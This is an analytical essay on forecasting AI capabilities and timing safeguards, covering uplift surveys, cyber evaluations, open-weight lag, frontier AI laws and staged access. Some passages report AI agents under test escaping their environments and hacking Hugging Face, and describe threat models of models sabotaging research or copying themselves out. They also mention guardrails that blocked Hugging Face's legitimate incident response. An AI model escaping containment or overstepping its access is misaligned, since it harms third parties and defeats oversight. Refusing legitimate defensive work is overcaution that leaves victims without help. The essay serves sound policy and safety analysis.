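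OpenAI predicted the change better than the forecasters did. Its safety report on Deep Research, a tool released before the new rating system, said its models were "on the cusp" of giving novices meaningful help with known biological threats, and that it expected to cross its High threshold in the near future. It applied the High rating in July. OpenAI had the advantage of seeing its own test results, and it also decides when to apply the rating.

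The cybersecurity and autonomy forecasts came true within a few months, but we can learn little from them about danger thresholds because OpenAI did not yet expect severe harm at the Medium level.

### Too low on a written test, too high in the laboratory

*Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards* (Williams, Righetti and colleagues, 2025) reports one of two surveys on AI and biology run by the Forecasting Research Institute. The respondents were 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 superforecasters, who are people with an unusually good record of predicting events. Their median forecast for when a model would match the best of five teams of virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test was after 2030. The researchers then had teams of virologists take the test and found that OpenAI's o3, released in April 2025, had already matched the best team, at least five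 years earlier than forecast.

The experts' median estimate of the chance of a human-caused epidemic killing more than 100,000 people in 2028 was 0.3%, but it rose to 1.5% when they assumed that a model had matched the top team. Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards* adds that models had probably also gained another of the listed abilities, strong performance on long written questions about biological threats.

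The institute's other survey was about the Active Site trial, in which novices attempted laboratory tasks with or without AI models. Before the results were known, Parry and colleagues asked 77 superforecasters, biosecurity experts and virologists what share of participants would complete all three core tasks.

| Group | Forecast without models | Forecast with models |
|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters (30) | 8% | 16% |
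| Virologists (17) | 30% | 40% |
| All forecasters (77) | 12% | 27% |
| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

The overall forecast implied that about 21 of the 77 novices with models would succeed, but only four did. Virologists' forecasts were the least accurate, though with only 17 virologists the difference between the groups is uncertain. The gap between their two median forecasts was ten percentage points, compared with eight for the superforecasters, so they mainly overestimated the novices rather than the models. People who have worked in a laboratory for years may forget how hard the work was to learn.

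The forecasters were clearly wrong about how many novices would finish, but they may have been closer on the relative benefit of models. Going from 12% to 27% multiplies the odds of success by about 2.7, and the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling.

The two surveys support opposite conclusions because one covered a model's knowledge and the other covered what a novice can do with the model's help. Epoch AI therefore goes too far when it treats the virology result as evidence that experts underestimated uplift.

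The experts' conditional forecast in the earlier survey implied that the news about o3 should raise their estimate of epidemic risk fivefold. But in the later survey, taken after that news, the median estimate for a similar disaster in 2028 was again 0.3%. This is only a hint that people had stopped treating the test as a strong sign of danger, because the two surveys had different participants and slightly different definitions. Learning the trial's results did not change the estimate much either. Of the 65 people who answered a follow-up, 26 lowered their forecast, 30 left it unchanged and nine raised it, and the median fell from 0.3% to 0.2%.

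Forecasters may now have overcorrected. After seeing the results, they expected 7% of novices with models to succeed if Active Site repeated the trial in 2026, and 11% in 2030. This implies that five years of better models would raise the success rate by only about six percentage points. That seems low, given how often forecasters have underestimated the models themselves.

### Forecasts for 2026

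Experts have continued to underestimate how fast models improve. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports an April and May 2026 survey of members of the institute's regular panel. They predicted the longest task, measured by how long it takes a human, that a model would complete with 80% reliability by the end of the year. The median forecast was 3.4 hours among experts and 3.5 hours among superforecasters. On 8 May, three days before the survey closed, METR put Claude Mythos Preview at 3 hours 6 minutes.

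An earlier forecast by the same panel was off by years. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, the median expert forecast scores of 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030 on the hard section of LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming benchmark. The best model had scored 53% by the end of 2025, according to Todd's *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026). The forecast was off by as many years as the one on virology, although programming is mainly a test of useful work. Experts seem to underestimate how well AI will do on written and automatically scored tests, whether or not the skill is hazardous.

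In October 2026, Todd reviewed 18 months of forecasts. He found that superforecasters and the public had underestimated progress the most, AI experts had underestimated it somewhat less, and company leaders had been slightly too optimistic. Superforecasters expected the combined annualized revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic to reach $90 billion by the end of 2026, but it had reached $100 billion by July.

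Todd's own forecasts also mostly predicted slower progress than occurred, and he gives two reasons. In early 2025 it was unclear whether the faster progress of the previous year would last, so he often assumed a rate halfway between the old trend and the new one. He also misread how benchmark scores rise. When a score is low, going from 2% to 4% can be as big a step as going from 10% to 20%, so a model that seems to be barely improving may be about to improve a lot.

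*AI 2027*, a detailed scenario published in 2025, overestimated the overall pace of AI progress but underestimated revenue. It describes AI taking over AI research and becoming superhuman within about two years. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) estimated in February that progress on measurable quantities was running at about 65% of the scenario's pace, and they raised the estimate to about 75% in July. The scenario put the largest AI company's annualized revenue at $38 billion in September 2026, when Anthropic's was about $65 billion by Todd's count.

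There are far fewer checkable forecasts of danger for 2026. Ajeya Cotra, who came third in AI Digest's 2025 contest, gave a 10% chance that AI research would be almost fully automated by the end of this year. On the blog Planned Obsolescence, she defined this to mean that the leading company's technical progress would slow by less than a quarter if it dismissed all its technical staff. No company will run that experiment, so people may still disagree in January about whether the threshold was met. AI Digest's new survey, described in AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026*, includes questions on uplift, but most of the survey's outcomes will not be known until the year ends.

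AISI, which evaluates models, also tended to expect danger too late, though its expectations were less formal than the survey forecasts. It was surprised by how soon models beat its hardest simulated network, and it had already had to shorten its estimate of how long cyber time horizons take to double.

### Revenue as a measure of usefulness

In *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2025) argues that models' test scores have been growing faster than their usefulness. Models are becoming impressive as fast as people who expect human-level AI soon predict, he says, but "more useful at the rate the long timelines people predict". He points out that companies have to train models separately for skills such as using a web browser or building financial models in Excel. A system that learned like a person would pick these up on the job. If he is right, models could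 reach a danger threshold that depends on raw skill well before most firms get much out of them.

Revenue is the best evidence against him. It grew about 4.8-fold in 2025, faster than even AI Digest's forecasters expected. Cotra, who placed third, predicted only $17 billion. She confused annualized revenue with total revenue for the year, as some others may have, but this probably made little difference because she got her forecast by multiplying the starting value she was given. Part of the error came from that value being out of date, and the rest came from growth that nobody expected.

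But revenue measures what buyers pay, which can differ from what they gain. The developers in METR's first trial liked AI tools that were slowing them down, and their subscriptions would still have counted as revenue. AI companies also charge many customers according to how much computing the models use. An agent that needs 20 attempts at a task can earn its developer about 20 times as much as one that succeeds immediately, though the customer gets the same result. Revenue can also understate what people gain, because it leaves out everything they do with free versions.

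Revenue is also a poor way to date a usefulness threshold. It rises as thousands of customers each decide that a model is good enough for something, and no point on the curve marks when practitioners began to delegate. Most of the growth in 2025 came before delegation became common among programmers at the end of that year. Changes in the growth rate are more informative. Revenue grew by about 14% a month on average in 2025, and by at least 18% a month from December 2025 to July 2026, when many programmers were handing over whole tasks. The faster growth fits the programmers' accounts, though price changes and new products could also have contributed.

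Patel's remark seems more accurate for the economy as a whole. The $30.4 billion was about 0.03% of world output. Todd notes that most forecasters correctly expected no large effect on economic output or employment by now. *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, a survey of economists, AI company employees and three other groups, found that the median respondent in each group expected substantial advances in AI by 2030 but US growth of only 2.5% a year, compared with official medium-run forecasts of about 2%. AI can be extremely useful to a few kinds of worker, and bring in a lot of revenue from them, while barely changing most jobs. For those workers, Patel seems to have been too pessimistic.

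### Whether usefulness or danger was harder to predict

Forecasters made their largest errors about danger, and those errors went in both directions. Their forecasts for the written virology test were at least five years too late, while in the laboratory they expected about five times as many novices with models to succeed as actually did. Their errors about usefulness were mostly smaller and mostly in one direction, with revenue arriving several months earlier than forecast. The exceptions were LiveCodeBench Pro, where the error was large, and SWE-bench Verified, where it went the other way. The same forecasters answered questions about both software and hacking, and their errors in the two areas were about equal once the starting values were corrected.

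This comparison rests on very few questions. Of the four on danger in AI Digest's survey, two concerned ratings well below severe harm and one depends on whether a precautionary flag counts, so only the Cybench question gives a clear result. The virology test and the Active Site trial add one each. Although 421 people answered the Cybench question, it provides only one outcome to check. The outcomes were also not independent, since a few models set most of the year-end scores and one unusually good release could have changed several answers at once. None of these questions was about when practitioners would start delegating whole tasks, or when a developer would confirm that a model had crossed a danger threshold.

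## When safeguards need to be ready

A developer that starts building safeguards when it flags a model has only until the release date to finish them. Let F be the date of the flag, B the time it takes to build and test the safeguards, and R the release date. The safeguards are on time if

F + B ≤ R.

For GPT-6 Astra, the gap between F and R was 27 days, so work on any safeguard that took longer than that had to start before F. If a new filter took 90 days, for example, OpenAI would have had to start it by 5 June, 63 days before it flagged the model.

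27 days was probably enough for OpenAI because it had been building similar safeguards for weaker models since at least February. Even so, AISI did not have time to finish testing the monitoring of Astra. With Claude Opus 4 and ChatGPT agent the gap was zero, so Anthropic and OpenAI had to finish their safeguards before telling anyone that the models needed them.

An alert threshold set below the critical level, where a model becomes dangerous, can give a developer time to prepare safeguards. In March 2025, Google reported that Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview had passed its alert threshold for cyberattacks. *How to Say No to the Next AI Release* (Newman, Raman and colleagues, 2025) reports that Google thought new versions might reach the critical level within a few months, so it sped up its work on safeguards.

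How low to set the alert depends on how fast models improve. AISI estimated in February that the length of the cyber tasks models can complete doubles every 4.7 months. At that rate, a developer that wants three months' warning should set its alert at about 64% of the task length it considers dangerous (2^(−3/4.7) ≈ 0.64). This works only if progress is smooth. On AISI's hardest simulated network, OpenAI's models went from no successes with GPT-5.6 Sol to success in every completed run with Astra, so no alert level between the two would have given any warning.

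### How soon anyone can download the same ability

Astra's safeguards do nothing to stop someone from using a different model. An open-weight model is one whose weights, the numbers it learned in training, are available for anyone to download. People can run it on their own computers, where the developer can't monitor them, and can remove its safeguards. The open-weight lag is the time between a capability appearing in the best closed model and in an open-weight one. Defences outside the company, such as repairs to widely used software, are on time if

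S + M ≤ C + L,

where S is the date defenders start, M is the time they need, C is the date the capability appears in a closed model, and L is the lag.

Recent estimates put leading open-weight models four to seven months behind the frontier in hacking ability. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* found in July 2026 that the gap had narrowed to that range from six to ten months through most of 2025. GLM-5.2, from the Chinese company Z.ai, matched closed models released four months earlier on short tasks, but on simulated networks it only matched Claude Opus 4.5, which was nearly seven months older. CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, also found GLM-5.2 about four months behind on hacking. In *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, Barry reports an estimated lag of six to seven months for its successor,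 GLM-5.3.

The lag in general ability can be much shorter. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, calculated that Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, was only 64 days behind when its weights came out on 4 November. Amazon's Ergo, the leading American open-weight model, was 175 days behind. But the 64-day figure is a poor basis for planning safeguards against hacking. If that lag applied to hacking, an open-weight model would have matched Astra by 6 November, but AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reports that the Kimi model could not complete AISI's hardest network, which Astra had completed. On three other networks it matched a closed model from June, which implies a lag of about five months.

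All of these estimates measure how long an open model took to match an earlier closed one. Defenders need to know how long open models will take to match today's best closed model, which nobody can measure in advance. In July, AISI warned that its figures did not show whether open models would repeat the large jump that Claude Mythos Preview had made in April. In September, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) judged in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, an analysis published by Anthropic, that an open model with similar abilities had arrived. The gap after Mythos Preview was about five months, within AISI's range, so this one case supports the estimates.

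If the same range holds for Astra, an open-weight equivalent will appear between 3 January and 3 April 2027. How much time defenders have before then depends on when they can start.

| Defenders start | Days left with a four-month lag | Days left with a seven-month lag |
|---|---|---|
| 7 August (OpenAI flags Astra) | 149 | 239 |
| 3 September (limited release) | 122 | 212 |
| 5 November (GPT-6 Cyber) | 59 | 149 |

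Suppose a software company needs 120 days to search its products and repair what it finds. If it got Astra on 3 September, it would finish on 1 January, two days before the earliest date. If it had to wait for GPT-6 Cyber, it would finish on 5 March, and would be on time only if the lag was at least six months. OpenAI's restrictions kept Astra's hacking skills from criminals, but they also shortened some defenders' preparation time by 63 days.

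A security fix protects users only once they install it, and publishing it can help attackers until then. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* describes a test in which GLM-5.3 studied security fixes for the Firefox browser that were already public but had not yet reached users. For six releases, it turned the fixes into working attacks, at a cost of roughly $1,000 each.

### Danger before release

Both inequalities assume that danger begins at release. METR's *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* argues that testing just before release suits products such as cars and toys, which mainly endanger the people who use them. A powerful model can endanger the public before its developer releases it. Somebody could steal it, or employees could misuse it in secret. The model could also pursue goals nobody intended, for example by sabotaging research or copying itself to computers outside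 the developer's control.

METR adds that training a model is harder to undo than using one. A company can switch off a public service to end the risk from it, but the weights remain at risk of theft for as long as the company keeps them. METR compares this with research on dangerous pathogens, where governments require strict security long before anyone has a product to sell.

The 2026 break-ins by models under test are strong evidence for the part of this argument about models acting on their own, but weaker evidence about theft or secret misuse by staff. Together, METR's points imply that different safeguards need to be ready at different times.

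| Safeguard | Main threat | Needed before |
|---|---|---|
| Security for the weights | theft | training produces a model worth stealing |
| Sealed test environments and monitoring of agents | accidents and sabotage by the model | agents start working in training or tests |
| Limits on staff access | misuse by insiders | wide internal use |
| Refusals, filters and customer checks | misuse by customers | first outside access |
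| Repairs to outside software | attackers with another model | an open-weight model catches up |

METR's minimum standard is that developers test for dangerous capabilities before a model comes into wide internal use. Astra shows why. OpenAI's staff were already working with the model when they flagged it, so the gap between F and R was negative for internal use. OpenAI had to pause some of that work, which is the only way a developer can gain time once internal use has begun.

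Internal models also change constantly, and a company may use one for months without releasing it. For risks from misaligned models, METR therefore considers regular assessments of a whole company much more promising than a single assessment of each model at release (*June 2026 progress report*, 2026). 80,000 Hours' *Landmark new METR report* describes one such exercise, in which a tester spent three weeks inside Anthropic pretending to be an evil Claude and working out how to run an unauthorized copy of the model there.

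Outsiders can do this only if the company cooperates. Anthropic had the right to remove confidential information from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), and it removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said the details could help other developers move faster, which is a reasonable concern. METR could still publish its main conclusions and disclose the removals. But readers have to trust METR's judgement on how much models are speeding up the development of their successors, which is the most important question for internal deployment.

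Mills reported that some people at OpenAI and Anthropic want to keep future models inside the companies permanently. This would end misuse by customers but none of the other dangers METR lists. It would also prevent outside defenders from using the models.

### What should trigger the duty to protect

A law or company policy needs a trigger that makes safeguards compulsory. The earliest one available is training compute, the amount of calculation used to train a model, because a developer knows roughly how much it will use before training starts. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk once its training takes more than 10²⁵ operations, and California's SB 53 sets its threshold for frontier models at 10²⁶. But compute is a crude guide to danger. Two models trained with the same amount can differ greatly in how good they are at hacking, and developers keep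 finding ways to get the same ability with less compute. It works best as a way to decide which models need testing.

Danger tests are much more closely related to the hazard, but they can be slow, and each company chooses its own. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) shows that one company's model can trigger safeguards while another company's more capable model does not. In April 2026, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 completed AISI's 32-step simulated attack in 2 of 10 attempts, and OpenAI rated it High, which triggered the company's safeguards. Anthropic's Mythos Preview completed the attack in 6 of 10 attempts, but Anthropic has no cyber threshold, so its restrictions on the model were voluntary.

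Anterola and colleagues propose, as a shared minimum, requiring extra safeguards as soon as a model can complete the whole attack. They fix the amount of computing a model may use in the test, because models get further with more. To prevent one lucky run from deciding the result, they also require the lower end of a confidence interval to be above zero. However, with the interval they chose, a single success always meets that condition. Requiring two or three successes would be a simple fix.

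Public release is the easiest event to verify. But if METR is right, it comes too late for every safeguard except those against customer misuse and, perhaps, repairs to outside software.

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. It will require frontier developers with over $500 million in annual revenue to publish safety frameworks and report critical safety incidents within 72 hours, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). SB 53 uses the same revenue threshold for its main duties. These thresholds work only if developers reach them by the time their models become dangerous.

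The largest developers have mostly earned substantial revenue before their models became dangerous. OpenAI was earning billions of dollars a year when it flagged the possible dangers of ChatGPT agent in 2025. But it was not selling language models when it warned about GPT-2 in 2019, so a revenue test would not have covered it then. SB 53 adds a delay by counting revenue from the previous calendar year. A start-up that earned $100 million in 2026 could train a dangerous model in February 2027 and earn billions from it that year, yet SB 53's main duties would not apply to it until January 2028. A revenue test also works poorly for open-weight developers, because their models can spread around the world without earning them much.

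The argument for a revenue test is that it is easy to check and spares small firms the paperwork. Few companies with little revenue can afford to train a leading model, so the test may miss only a few developers. A law could cover those developers by applying to any company that exceeds either the revenue threshold or a danger threshold.

### What the laws reach

Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) point out in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* that SB 53 covers a developer's internal use of its models as well as its releases. That makes it better suited to METR's concerns than a law that covers only products. However, SB 53 requires developers to follow frameworks they write themselves, so a company can comply by writing one that commits it to little. The fine for a violation is at most $1 million.

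Many AI companies' safety frameworks promised little. Stelling and colleagues scored 12 of them against practices from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic's scored highest, at 34%, and the median was 18%. Most companies used phrases such as "may consider" for major steps like pausing development, and promises that vague are hard to enforce. Several companies have since rewritten their frameworks, so the scores are out of date.

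The EU can impose much larger penalties. Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to evaluate general-purpose models, restrict their sale and fine providers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, as The Next Web reported that month. For a company with $65 billion in annual turnover, 3% is almost $2 billion.

It is less clear whether the Commission can use these powers before a model is released. Reuters, citing Bloomberg, reported on 4 December that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic as soon as that month, because their agents had escaped from tests and hacked other systems. Some lawyers argue that the AI Act's research exemption covers such tests, according to The Next Web's *EU investigates OpenAI and Anthropic over agent hacks* (2026). If they are right, the EU's strongest penalties would not apply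 during testing, when these accidents happened.

The United States relied on early access to models in 2026. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) describes a June executive order that called for a voluntary framework that would let the government examine leading models up to 30 days before release. Even if OpenAI had handed over Astra on the day it flagged the model, the government would have had only 27 days to examine it.

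The order disclaimed any licensing requirement. But on 12 June, three days after Claude Fable 5 went on general sale, the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models. Anthropic restored them on 1 July. Lawfare's analysis calls the result a licensing system in practice. Withdrawing a model after release can disrupt customers who have started to rely on it, and it is impossible with an open-weight model because nobody can recall the copies.

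The framework does not yet cover open models, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reported that in August the administration appeared to be considering ways to regulate them. But American rules would have limited effect on weights that a Chinese company publishes.

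### Estimating harm by type of access

To decide how strict access should be, a developer needs some idea of how much harm each kind of access would cause. For each type of attack, Anterola and colleagues calculate

expected harm = N × P × h,

where N is the number of attempts a year, P is the chance that an attempt succeeds, and h is the harm from each success. A model's contribution is the expected harm with the model minus the expected harm without it. They then multiply this added harm by an exposure factor that depends on access. The factor is 1 for a service open to the public and less than 1 for restricted access. For open weights it can be more than 1, because people can copy the model, retrain it and remove its safeguards.

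In a hypothetical case, criminals make 1,000 attempts a year and each success does $1 million of damage. Without the model, 1% of attempts succeed, so expected harm is $10 million a year. With the model, 2% succeed and expected harm is $20 million, so the model adds $10 million. If restricted access cuts exposure to a tenth, the model adds $1 million instead. The reduction applies only to the added harm, because restricting the model doesn't prevent crimes that people would have committed without it.

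The open-weight lag limits how long restrictions help. Suppose an equally capable open-weight model appears after six months, with an exposure factor of 3.

| Developer's choice | Added harm, first six months | Added harm, next six months | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public release | $5 million | $15 million | $20 million |
| Restricted access | $0.5 million | $15 million | $15.5 million |
| Restricted access, and defenders bring the success rate back to 1% by month six | $0.5 million | $0 | $0.5 million |

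Restricting access saves $4.5 million by itself and helps save another $15 million if defenders use the time well. Most of the restriction's value in this example therefore depends on what defenders do while it lasts.

Anterola and colleagues also work through a case with real figures, starting from an estimate that cybercrime costs the world about $500 billion a year, with a 90% interval of $100 billion to $1 trillion. They calculate that offering a model as capable as Mythos Preview to the public would add about $68 billion a year. To keep the added harm below $1 billion, restricted access would have to cut exposure to about 1.5% of its level under public access, far below the 10% in the invented case.

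Anterola and colleagues acknowledge that these numbers are only illustrative, since they chose most of the inputs themselves. Their $1 billion limit comes from SB 53, which applies it to damage from a single incident, but they compare it with a year's total damage from many smaller crimes. They also assume that defenders gain nothing from AI, although 73% of the added harm comes from phishing and other common crimes, against which they think defensive AI is most advanced. If defensive AI prevented three-quarters of the added harm from those crimes, the total would fall to about $31 billion. That would still be far above their limit, so their conclusion about public access is more reliable than their estimate of the harm.

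Keeping a model inside the company is the only option that clearly passes their test. But their formula covers people who misuse a model to attack others, and leaves out accidents caused by the model itself. For example, models that OpenAI was testing internally broke into Hugging Face.

For biology, they found too little evidence to calculate a figure. They do correct the argument that a single difficult step keeps an attacker's chances low, because there may be several ways to get past that step. If each of three independent ways of acquiring a material has a 5% chance of working, someone who can try all three has about a 14% chance of acquiring it.

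### Too early or too late

Early safeguards have drawbacks even when they work. Hugging Face wanted AI help investigating a break-in by OpenAI's agents. Guardrails on leading American models blocked its requests, so it used GLM-5.2 instead, Axios reported. The safeguards hindered the victim during an emergency, and the developers that had put more effort into safety lost a user to one that had put in less.

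Monitoring also costs money. If a developer pays for it, as OpenAI did with Astra, and its rivals don't, that developer will have higher prices or less computing power for research. Stelling and colleagues found that several companies measure their risk relative to competitors, which could weaken standards across the industry over time.

A precautionary flag may also be a false alarm. In the invented case, restricting access to a dangerous model prevents $9 million of harm a year, or $750,000 a month. If the restriction blocks $200,000 worth of legitimate work each month, it is worth imposing only when the chance that the model is dangerous is above about 27%. A developer with strong evidence of danger should restrict access at once, but one that just can't rule out a small chance of it might do more harm than good by doing the same.

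A developer can loosen a filter next week if customers complain, but it can't retrieve stolen weights or undo an epidemic. Because that damage is irreversible, a much smaller risk justifies acting early on security and containment than on a filter against common fraud. Security also interferes less with customers, who rarely notice how a company protects its weights. Security and containment should therefore be in place before anyone knows whether the model is dangerous. Broad filters can wait for better evidence, as long as the developer has built and tested them and can switch them on quickly.

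### Staged access, pausing and resilience

Developers stage access to try to give defenders a model's benefits before attackers have them. The best evidence for this approach is Project Glasswing, whose members found more than 10,000 flaws in critical software with Mythos Preview, according to Fasano and colleagues. That figure comes from Anthropic, and finding a flaw is easier than getting a repair to every user. Even some open-weight developers stage their releases. According to Abdullahi in *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity*, Z.ai held back the weights of GLM-5.3 while it completed safety work.

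The main objection to staged access is that the developer decides whom to protect. A large software company is likely to get early access, while a town council or the volunteer who maintains a small code library may not hear about the programme until the open-weight lag is nearly over. Widening access helps them, but also makes it more likely that a criminal will get in with a false identity or a stolen account. If exposure has to fall to 1.5% of the public level, there is little room for such mistakes. Staged access probably works best when the first users can protect many others, as the makers of browsers and operating systems can.

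A pause gives a developer more time when F + B would otherwise fall after R. Newman and colleagues argue that companies' plans must include withholding a model that approaches an intolerable level of risk. They want independent bodies to help set these levels, with a margin of safety, because a company that profits from a release should not be the only judge of whether it is safe. OpenAI halted some of its training for two weeks, which shows that a leading company can stop briefly without collapsing.

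When one company pauses, other developers keep working. Delaying Astra by three months would have given OpenAI more time to improve its safeguards. But if its rivals' progress did not depend on Astra, an open-weight equivalent would still have arrived on the same date, and defenders who could not use Astra during the pause would have had three fewer months to prepare with it. A pause can therefore help prevent internal accidents while making an outside threat worse, unless the company shares the model with defenders or its competitors also pause.

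An agreement among developers would avoid this problem, but support for one is far from universal. *Internal Models Escape OpenAI and Anthropic* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) describes two open letters from the summer of 2026, one calling for controls on the pace of AI development and the other defending the importance of open-weight models. An agreement that slowed only closed models would shorten the lag and leave defenders with less warning.

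People who favour resilience expect dangerous abilities to spread whatever any one developer does, so they would rather make society harder to hurt. Clem Delangue, the head of Hugging Face, told The Next Web that the systems used to stop one attack can fend off millions more. This approach does not depend on predicting the lag correctly, and better-protected software also helps against attackers who have no AI.

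Papadatos, a critic The Next Web also quotes, replies that attackers adapt faster than defenders. A hospital can't change its tactics in a week the way a ransomware gang can. Events in autumn 2026 gave some support to both sides. So many critical software flaws became public in October that people called it "Black October". *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* (Lambert, 2026) cites a report that the specialists who respond to cyberattacks were under strain. Lambert thinks the system seems to be working, because more people and money are going into repairs. He also expects the rise in reported flaws to take a long time to level off.

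Systems are least resilient where defenders are slowest to act. A hospital that installs updates every three months can stay exposed for 90 days after a fix is published, however early someone found the flaw. If an attacker can turn the published fix into a working attack for $1,000, finding flaws sooner won't protect the hospital during that time. The hospital would gain more from faster updates, or from backups that let it keep treating patients after a break-in.
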